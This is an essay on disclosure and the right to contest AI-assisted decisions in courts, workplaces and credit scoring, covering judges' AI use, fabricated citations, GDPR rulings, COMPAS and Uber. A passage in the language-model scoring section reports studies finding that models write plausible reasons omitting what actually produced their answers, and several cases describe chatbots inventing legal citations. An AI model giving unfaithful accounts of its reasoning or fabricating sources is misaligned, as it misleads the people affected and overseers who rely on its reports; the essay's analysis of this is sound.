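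The survey's list of tools included the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis, the databases in which American lawyers look up cases, and judges used such legal tools more than general chatbots. They most commonly used AI for legal research (30%), followed by document review (16%). The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that most federal judges have chatbots write their rulings. Often, other people in a judge's chambers use AI. About 40% of the judges reported that others in their chambers used it for legal research, more than the share who did so themselves. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI, and another 18% discouraged it without formally forbidding it.

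Only 22% of the judges surveyed replied, so the 62% who reported using AI should not be quoted as the share of all federal judges. With 112 replies, chance alone gives that figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who didn't answer are a larger problem. If none of them had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies don't show where between them the true share lies. Jaitley and colleagues point out that the bias could run either way, since judges interested in AI may have been keener to answer while others may have been uncomfortable revealing their use. Response rates also varied by court, from 34% of bankruptcy judges to 12% of appeal judges, and the six appeal judges who replied are too few to draw conclusions about them as a group. It is safe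 to conclude that a good number of federal judges have tried AI and that only a minority of those who answered used it regularly.

### The Neals and Wingate orders

In July 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained invented material. Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, fake quotations attributed to defendants and references to people not involved in the case.

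An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual checks. Lawyers in the two cases found the errors. A defense lawyer wrote to Neals about them, and the state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify his order. Neals withdrew his opinion, and Wingate replaced his order.

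Someone who thinks responsibility is enough can find support in these cases. The rulings had written reasons, the other side read them closely, and the judges corrected them within days. An "AI-assisted" label would not have corrected the invented quotations. Afterward, Wingate began requiring a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. Neals put in writing a ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review.

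But the parties had to find the mistakes themselves, and these were unusually easy to find. A lawyer knows who her client's opponents are and can look up a quotation. She would have found it much harder to notice that a draft gave too little weight to one of her arguments if it quoted every case correctly. Many litigants have no lawyer, and according to the English guidance, they rarely have the skills to verify legal information.

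The judges' public explanations also came late, only after Grassley wrote to them on 6 October, nearly three months after the rulings. Wingate had earlier blamed clerical errors. If no senator had taken an interest, the parties might never have had a confirmed explanation of how false statements got into a ruling on their case. None of the changes the committee reported would alter this, because they all concern checking drafts rather than telling the parties.

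Holding a judge responsible for a decision is supposed to make her careful, but it can only do so if she knows which risks to look for. A judge who knows that a draft came from a chatbot will look for invented cases, but she may look for other faults if she thinks a clerk wrote it. So even people who would not tell the parties about AI use have reason to insist that clerks and interns tell the judge.

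### When a judge copies the reasons

Canadian law already has a test for judges who issue reasons written by other people. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), a family had sued over brain damage that a child suffered at birth, and won at trial. The judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written submissions, without saying so. The defendants argued that he had not really decided the case.

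The Supreme Court of Canada refused to set the judgment aside on that ground. It presumes that judges do their job independently and impartially. To rebut that presumption, the party who complains of copying must show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge did not put his mind to the issues. Copying alone doesn't prove this, and neither does a failure to name the source. The judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Supreme Court then reviewed the judgment for ordinary errors and reversed parts of it.

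Under this test, reasons don't have to be original, so a ruling is not void merely because a chatbot wrote most of it. But the test works because the parties can see what the judge copied. The defendants in *Cojocaru* had the family's submissions, so they could count the copied paragraphs, and they had already had a chance to answer every argument in them. A chatbot's draft exists only in the judge's account with the software company. Neither side has read it, and it may contain a point that nobody raised at the trial. Without disclosure, the party who must rebut the presumption has no evidence unless the software makes a mistake that reveals its use.

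That happened in a Quebec dispute over payments to a care home, although the decision-maker was a private arbitrator, not a judge. The home claimed about $1.2 million for places it had kept available, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was late. The home and its association then looked up the authorities he had cited. Three court decisions, an article and an earlier arbitration award did not exist, and a real tribunal decision did not support the point he cited it for. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled the arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026).

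A court that reviews a Quebec arbitration award may not reopen the merits, so Sheehan could not annul it for getting the law wrong. He thought the result was compatible with earlier rulings on similar clauses, but he objected to how the arbitrator had reached it. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to have him decide. Since every authority the arbitrator relied on for his own reasoning was invented or wrong, Sheehan concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to review what came back. Sheehan also pointed out that the purpose of keeping deliberations secret is to ensure that an award reflects the arbitrator's opinion and nobody else's. Judges cite that secrecy as a reason not to reveal how they worked, but on his reading it is a poor defense for a decision-maker who let something else form the opinion.

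He kept the ruling narrow. An award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. An appeal court, which can consider the merits, might also uphold a correct decision despite a fault in how it was made.

A similar question has now arisen about a judge's own ruling. The Superior Court of Quebec awarded more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and the defendants have appealed, alleging that the reasons cite Supreme Court decisions that don't exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes it as the first allegation of its kind against a Canadian court decision. Nobody has established that AI was responsible, and the article adds that counts of fictitious citations include only those that somebody caught. Holding the judge responsible for the ruling deals with part of the problem, because the appeal court can decide whether the cited cases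 exist and whether the judgment stands without them. But it can't tell from the text how the citations got there, and under *Cojocaru* that may affect whether the judge really decided the case.

### Whether AI-written reasons show how the judge decided

A judge may change her mind while writing her own reasons. Sheehan quotes the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people who decide cases often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. A judge who gives a chatbot the outcome and asks it for reasons skips the step that might have shown her a mistake. The chatbot could probably have written a respectable ruling for the other side too, so the quality of its reasons is weak evidence that the outcome is right.

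One reply is that the reasons humans give are often no better as a record of how they decided. Judges sometimes decide by instinct and find the arguments afterwards, and an appeal court cannot know whether they did. *Cojocaru* itself shows that the law does not require a judge to write her own sentences. This reply seems right for pure questions of law. If the judgment's reading of the contract is correct, the losing party has had the correct answer, whoever put it into words.

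Findings of fact and discretionary decisions are harder for this view. An appeal court usually accepts a trial judge's view of which witness to believe unless it is plainly wrong, because the judge saw the witnesses and the appeal court did not. If AI wrote that part and the judge merely found it plausible, the appeal court is deferring to a judgment that nobody made. It also cannot know this, because the paragraph will look like any other finding about a witness. The Quebec courts list credibility among the things to keep away from AI, and the English position statement protects the judge's assessment of evidence. Both restrictions are right, but neither gives the losing party a way to find out that a judge has broken it.

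### Whether the law-clerk comparison survives

The comparison with clerks is sound in one respect, because courts have never promised that the judge wrote every word, and a party who assumes otherwise has misunderstood how courts work. Sheehan accepted this when he said the ban on delegation does not stop decision-makers from using researchers, clerks or translation aids, as long as the decision-makers remain responsible for the writing.

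The comparison with a law clerk fails in other respects. A judge picks her clerk, learns where he is careless and can ask him why he left a case out. He can tell her what he read and what he thought about it. A chatbot will also answer, but its answer may not describe how it produced the draft, and the Quebec guidelines warn that these tools cannot explain their own reasoning in the legal sense. Few clerks would invent a Supreme Court decision, because they would probably lose their jobs. And a clerk works for one judge, whereas thousands of judges and lawyers may use the same model. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of contract, the same misreading may appear in the claimant's brief, the defendant's reply and the ruling. The adversarial process, which exposed the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi, would then be less likely to catch it.

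The role of clerks is also old and familiar to every lawyer, so a judge's silence about a clerk's draft misleads few of the people who read rulings for a living. Expectations about AI are less settled. In late 2025 the National Center for State Courts, an American research body, interviewed 13 judges who had adopted generative AI early. Its report, *Judicial use of generative AI*, says all of them thought judges must remain "the deciders". These judges were enthusiasts and can't represent all judges, but they too worried about how the public would see judges' use of AI, and the report mentions disclosure as one way to help.

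How far the comparison with a clerk still holds depends on the task. When a judge has AI build a timeline and checks every date against the file, the software has done less than a clerk normally does, and a notice in each case would tell the parties almost nothing they could use. When the software suggests which witness to believe or drafts the reasons for a sentence, the judge's signature shows who is to blame if the ruling is wrong, but it doesn't show who weighed the evidence. The losing party needs to know that too, because arguing that the judge failed to decide the case requires some evidence that she didn't decide it.

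## The view that notice is empty without the means to challenge

A litigant who thinks software decided her case needs evidence to prove it, and so does a worker or student who challenges an automated result. Supporters of a right to contest want disclosure to provide that evidence, and they think notice does little good without a way to challenge the decision.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observed that American proposals for regulating AI dealt mostly with whole systems and with checks before use. They argued for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process. They distinguished such rights by whether the law spells out the procedure or sets only a general standard, and by whether it guarantees only a fair process or also says what outcome the person is entitled to.

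Researchers disagree about how much contestability covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats it narrowly, as the ability to get a past decision changed. Alfrink (2024), in a doctoral thesis on designing AI systems that people can contest, takes a broader view, in which people have a continuing relationship with the humans who control a system and can get them to intervene. If a worker is wrongly dismissed, getting her job back is enough on the narrow view, but the broader view also requires the employer to deal with whatever went wrong.

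To challenge a decision made with AI, a person must know about it, get an explanation of her own result and see the data behind it. She also needs a reviewer who can change the result, enough time to prepare, protection from retaliation and a reply that addresses her argument. If she is right, the authority should correct the same fault in other people's cases.

### What a dismissed worker can do with each kind of information

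Suppose a delivery company dismisses any driver who scores below 70 for the quarter. Its software calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{output} + 0.3 \times \text{attendance} + 0.2 \times \text{customer rating},$$

with each item marked out of 100. One driver has 72 for output, 50 for attendance and 80 for her customer rating, so she scores 36 + 15 + 16 = 67 and loses her job. But she had taken some protected leave, which the law forbids the company to hold against her, and a clerk recorded it as absence. Her attendance should have been 60. That would have given her 36 + 18 + 16 = 70, and she would have stayed.

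If the company tells her only that it used an automated system, she can complain, ask questions or go to her union, but she can't say what the mistake was. She may well guess wrong and spend her appeal arguing about a customer who disliked her.

From the formula, she can see what the company counts and how heavily. She can use it to challenge the rule itself, for example by arguing that customers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents. She still doesn't know how she scored on each item. If the company also discloses those three scores, she can check the arithmetic, but she will find it correct. An attendance score of 50 might surprise her, but only if she knows roughly how many shifts she missed.

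A counterfactual explanation can take her closer. If the company tells her that she would have kept her job with an attendance of 60, she knows where to look. But she was three points short, and the company could have given her other explanations that were just as true. Each point of output adds half a point to the score, so six more would also have saved her job, as would 15 more points on her customer rating. Software that reports the smallest change would report the one about output. The driver would then conclude that she had worked too slowly and would never ask about her leave.

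Counterfactual explanations also take the recorded facts for granted. "You needed an attendance of 60" sounds like advice to turn up more often. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestation from recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a different one. A counterfactual suits recourse, but it helps with contestation only if it happens to mention the item that is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that the source of an error can also lie outside the model's logic, and this happened in the driver's case, where the formula worked correctly on a false number.

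The attendance records would show her the dates on which the company marked her absent, and she could prove the error by comparing them with the email approving her leave. To prove that the error mattered, she also needs an explanation, either the formula or a counterfactual showing whether she would have passed without the error. Otherwise the company can reply that she would have failed anyway.

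She may also need to know how the company counts leave. Say she had 40 shifts in the quarter, worked 20 and was on protected leave for four. If leave counts as attendance, she gets 24 out of 40, or 60. If the company instead drops those four shifts from the calculation, she gets 20 out of 36, or about 56. Her total would then be 68.7, and she would still lose her job even though every record was correct.

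Information can be useful without explaining how the software works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of a model's uncertainty about a decision. If drivers' scores typically move by four points from one quarter to the next for no clear reason, this driver's score of 67 is weak evidence that she is worse than one who scored 70, and she could argue this even if all her data were correct.

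### Getting the decision changed

The records give the driver a good case, but the driver is still out of work. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", with fixed deadlines, an impartial reviewer and a remedy. It adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that the company providing the system should not choose which cases reviewers hear.

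The driver's challenge depends heavily on the reviewer's powers. A personnel officer who may only check the calculation will confirm that her score is 67. He needs authority to correct the attendance figure, recalculate the score and reinstate her. Even that would not be enough if the company had deliberately decided to count protected leave as absence. Her records would then match company policy, so a reviewer who can correct data but can't set aside a rule would have to turn her down, and she would have to contest the policy in court.

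Time limits can defeat a good case too. If a driver has five days to appeal and the company takes a month to send her records, she will have to appeal before she knows what to say. The deadline should run from the day she gets the records. A quick review also matters more to her than it did to Eldridge, who could expect back pay if he won his benefits case. She may have missed her rent by the time the company admits its mistake.

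A dismissed driver has little left to fear from her employer except a bad reference, but her colleague who scored 71 has more to lose. If he asks for his attendance records and then gets the worst shifts, others will learn not to ask, and the company may take the lack of complaints as proof that its system works. Letting someone else bring the challenge helps. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, counts third parties among those who can contest algorithmic decisions. A union, for example, could ask for a whole depot's records without revealing which driver was worried.

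The reply should answer the point she raised. If it reads only "We have reviewed your case and the decision stands", she can't tell whether anyone opened the leave approval, and an employment tribunal has nothing to examine. A proper reply would list the records the reviewer checked, give the corrected score and, if the dismissal stands, explain why.

Finally, the company should find out how the leave came to be recorded as absence. If a clerk mistyped the entry, correcting it is enough, but if the personnel system records all parental leave as absence, the company has probably dismissed or warned other people by mistake and should recalculate their scores without waiting for them to complain. Citron's point that one correction to code can help everyone the flaw affects applies here. This only works if the person who hears the appeal can get the software changed.

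### When a language model gives the score

The driver's case is easy in one respect, because the company has a formula. Suppose the company instead gave her file to a language model and asked for a mark out of 100 with reasons. It would then have no weights to show her, because none of the model's billions of numbers is the weight for attendance.

The same file can also get different marks, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software usually picks among them partly at random. The driver might get 67 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday. The company can remove most of this randomness through the settings, but a repeatable mark can still depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents in the file.

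A model will give reasons when asked, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, and they may leave out what produced the mark. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

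Newer models have replaced all of these, and they may do better. But an employer that wants to rely on a model's stated reasons should have evidence that those reasons are accurate for that model and task. If the driver's file contained a manager's remark that she is "difficult", the model might lower her mark because of it and then write a sensible paragraph attributing the mark to attendance. She would use her appeal to argue about attendance, which had no effect on the mark, and nobody would discuss the remark.

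Records of what the system did are more reliable evidence than the model's account of itself. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the model's recommendation to the decision and its effects. For the driver, a good log would contain the exact file the model received, the model's version and settings, and all its output. She could see that her leave was entered as absence, and whether a manager ran the file four times and kept the lowest mark. The log would not show why the model gave 67, and a record that a manager opened the result for two minutes would not show what he thought about it.

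The prompt, meaning the instructions the company wrote for the model, shows what the company wanted. If the company told the model to treat any absence as a sign of low commitment, the driver can object to that as she would to any other rule. But the prompt doesn't prove that the model followed the instructions, so an instruction to ignore age is weak evidence that age had no effect.

Reruns can test whether the false leave record counted against her. Suppose the company runs her original file 20 times and she scores below 70 in 13 of them. It then corrects only the leave record, runs the file another 20 times, and she scores below 70 in four. That would be good evidence that the false record counted against her. The first set of runs would also show that her dismissal was partly luck, which is an argument against using the score to dismiss anyone. A single rerun would show very little, since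 the uncorrected file passes seven times in 20.

Reruns show how the model tends to behave, but even many of them can't establish what would have happened on the one occasion that lost the driver her job. They also require the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time she appeals. And they test only the changes that somebody thinks of trying, so if nobody suspects the word "difficult", nobody will delete it and run the file again. The driver or her representative should therefore be able to request particular reruns before going to court, because she may suspect things that the company would not.

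### What Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR provide

The European Union already gives people some of these rights through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. Under Article 15, people can find out whether an organization is processing data about them and get a copy. If the organization makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organization to give the same information about the logic without being asked.

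Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorized by a law that protects her interests, or made with her explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter if the driver's leave had been for illness. The GDPR does not cover criminal cases, so a bail score would fall under a separate EU directive.

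Much depends on the word "solely", because a company could argue that its software only produces a score and that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered a version of this argument in a credit dispute.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the ruling, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

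The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in what somebody else then does. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The ruling did not make every credit score illegal, since one of the exceptions might still apply.

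The same reasoning should apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers, if the employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. The answer is less clear if managers follow the score in, say, 70% of cases, because the CJEU set no percentage. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to make a manager review the score before rejecting an applicant. How much this protects applicants depends on how often the managers catch mistakes.

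### What a company has to explain

The CJEU considered the content of the explanation in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the ruling, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which could hardly explain the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what she would need. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, he also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

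In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation of an automated decision is to let the person give her view and challenge the result, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain terms. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

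*Two Means to an End Goal* notes that policy texts often don't specify whether an explanation should cover the system in general or the individual result, or whether it should come before or after the decision. The ruling settles part of this question, which legislators had left open, by allowing someone like CK to get an explanation of her own result after she receives that result.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual sufficient, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. That alone could be useless to the dismissed driver, as the example about output shows. But the CJEU pointed out that the general right of access in Article 15 covers checking whether the data are correct. A driver in the EU could therefore ask for both the counterfactual and her attendance records, and she should always do so.

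The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" fits language models badly. If a company asks a model to score someone and forwards the reasons the model wrote, those reasons may not describe what produced the score. The CJEU was not considering language models, and it is not yet clear what courts will accept. On a natural reading of the ruling, though, a company that can't say how its system reached a result has not explained that result, even if the model's stated reasons sound convincing.

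The rights are also slow to enforce. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough, but she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Both cases then went back to national courts. Few dismissed drivers could wait that long, although later claimants benefit from the settled law.

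People who benefit from the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may not do so for long. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package, which it presents as a way to cut administrative costs. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A draft of the member governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept this contract provision and the Commission's condition that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

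The changes to access requests could matter more to workers. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including successful claims by Uber and Ola drivers. Its researchers concluded that employers would have more grounds to refuse requests. For example, an employer could argue that a worker wanted her data to prepare for an employment dispute rather than to protect her personal data. Their concern is well founded, because a dismissed driver who asks for her attendance records is nearly always preparing for a dispute. However, the institute represents workers' interests, and its researchers were predicting how courts would apply rules not yet adopted. The present rules still apply. The governments agreed their position on the changes on 21 October, according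 to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations with Parliament can start only once it settles its own, which is due in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Employers often worry that people who know how a score works will manipulate it. A driver who knows that customer ratings count for 20% may start begging for five stars. But contesting a decision involves records of past events, such as last quarter's attendance, and seeing those records doesn't let anyone manipulate the score already based on them. The worry is more serious for systems that look for deliberate evasion, such as AI detectors. A student who learns which phrases made a detector flag her essay can avoid them next time and tell others to do the same. A university can reduce most of this risk by showing her the evidence in her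 own case and letting the appeal panel see the rest, but it shouldn't punish her on evidence that neither she nor the panel can examine.

It also matters how drivers would game a published formula. If they miss fewer shifts to raise their scores, the company gets what it wanted. If they can raise their scores without doing the job any better, the formula was already a poor measure of their work, and the company would do better to correct the formula than to keep it secret.

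Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold information, since a credit agency or software vendor may lose business if competitors copy its method. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the CJEU held that a company claiming a trade secret must hand the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A country can't impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austria had done. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which a reviewer might need if a company dismissed the lowest-scoring tenth of its drivers and one of them wanted the ranking checked.

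This is a reasonable compromise, but CK might have to trust a judge's reading of a formula that she never sees, and the judge may need an expert to understand it. American courts have faced the same difficulty over Eric Loomis's sentence in Wisconsin and teachers' ratings in Houston. Many errors can be corrected without revealing a secret. The driver's attendance records are about her, and no competitor could use them. If the company wants to keep its weights confidential, the reviewer can correct her attendance, have the score recalculated and tell her only that the result is now 70.

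The cost of handling appeals depends on how many people appeal and how much is at stake. If the delivery company dismisses 100 drivers a year over their scores, 30 appeal, and each appeal takes a reviewer four hours, the reviews take 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. That is a small commitment for a company that size if it prevents even a few wrongful dismissals. A lecturer who uses AI to mark ten weekly quizzes for 200 students has 2,000 marks that someone might dispute. Holding a formal hearing for each would be excessive, and it would be enough to promise to recheck any answer a student queries. The company's costs would rise sharply if it had to hire an expert and rerun a language model for every appeal. Part of that expense would come from choosing a system the company can't explain, so the company should include it when comparing the model with a simple formula.

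Appealing also takes the driver time and effort, so a right to contest helps confident and well-advised people most. Others will never use it, and some faults don't show up in any single case. The rejected applicants in the Stanford hiring study could not have seen the racial disparities even with complete records of their own cases. Finding such faults requires comparing thousands of results, which is why Kaminski and Urban wanted the right to contest in addition to checks on whole systems.

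## Disputes over scores that people could not inspect

A court can protect a trade secret by examining it in private, but only if somebody in the dispute can produce it. In Wisconsin and Houston, the authorities that used secret scores had never seen how the vendor calculated them. Uber understood its own software but refused to explain it to the drivers it had removed. Universities that accuse students of using AI often rely on detectors that neither the university nor the student can examine.

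### A prison sentence and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a larger group. It then rates, from one to ten, his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

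The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis received the scores as a bar chart, with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). Northpointe kept the weights and the method of calculation secret from both Loomis and the judge. A defense expert testified that the court couldn't tell whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

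Loomis argued that the scores violated due process because he could not check their accuracy, they were based on the behavior of a group, and they took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it replied that he could verify the 21 answers and had the same report as the judge.

That reply deals only with false entries. Even if all 21 answers were right, Loomis could not find out whether COMPAS gave too much weight to an old arrest. He also believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Because of the secrecy, neither side could prove its claim. The court did not establish how COMPAS used gender, but accepted its use as a way to make the scores more accurate.

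The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. A judge who considers COMPAS must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning to the judge with these limits and five cautions. The cautions are that Northpointe has kept the weights secret; that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals; that in some studies, researchers have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk; that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population; and that its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

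These cautions do little for the defendant. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders' scores still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much, and the defendant learns nothing new about his score. Loomis's report already included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them.

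The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because a defendant can appeal if the judge has none. But most judges can find another reason, and the court required little of the judge who sentenced Loomis. Although he had never seen the five cautions, the court upheld the sentence, largely because he said afterward that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. A judge may not know whether that is true, and Loomis had no way to test it.

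Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to assess the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record in each case. That would have given defendants something specific to challenge on appeal. She also wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the software worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

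The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so Wisconsin judges could keep considering COMPAS scores with the warning attached. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' due process rights. That seems right on the accuracy argument, because a warning that a score may be unreliable is a poor substitute for letting defendants show that it is.

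### Houston teachers and a rating nobody could reproduce

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers with a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributes to students' progress on standardized tests. The software company SAS ran the model. It compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it:

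$$\text{teacher index} = \frac{\text{value-added score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference meant nothing. For several years, student performance counted for half of a teacher's overall appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

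Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students the model linked to them. SAS withheld its equations and code from both the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores. Teachers also lacked most of the test results used to calculate the scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

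Finding a mistake in a score would not have helped a Houston teacher much. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. Citron had argued that correcting software is worth the expense because one correction helps many people, but Houston treated the effect on other teachers as a reason to leave an error in place.

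The teachers' union and nine teachers asked a federal court to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. They argued that teachers could not check the scores, that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the system was too vague for anyone to know how to improve, and that it treated teachers unequally.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas had to decide whether any of these claims should go to trial. He threw out the last three. The Constitution lets a government use a blunt tool if it has some rational link to a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with students' test progress. Teachers also knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score, which was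 definite enough.

Smith let the claim about checking the scores go ahead. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over positive drug tests. An appeal court overturned the dismissals because the men's urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. Houston's teachers similarly had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets. But he wrote that if a public employer can't make high-stakes decisions fairly with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy.

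Smith decided only that the district could not win this claim without a trial, although people sometimes describe the decision as a ruling that Houston's system was unconstitutional. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the trial never took place. Education Week (2017) reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

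The settlement binds only Houston, and other courts don't have to follow Smith's opinion. His reasoning is still useful to people who challenge scores because he separated two questions about accuracy. The teachers lost on whether the score measures good teaching, but they could still win on whether the vendor calculated it correctly by its own method.

### Uber, Ola and the reviewers in Krakow

Uber told four drivers that it had permanently closed their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber withheld the signals its fraud software had picked up and how the software weighed them, saying that these were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help other drivers evade detection.

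The drivers argued that Uber had dismissed them using software alone, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids, and owed them an explanation. Uber replied that its software only flagged accounts. Specialist employees then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

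The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber could not show that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase Fountain Court Chambers quotes from the judgment. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the reviewers worked in Krakow and that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. The court also had no example of the reviewers talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

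Evidence of what the reviewers did is a good test of human review. Uber described its procedure in detail, including internal protocols and a rule that two people had to agree, but none of this showed that the reviewers had ever disagreed with the software.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved. His message had also described the conduct that led to the closure.

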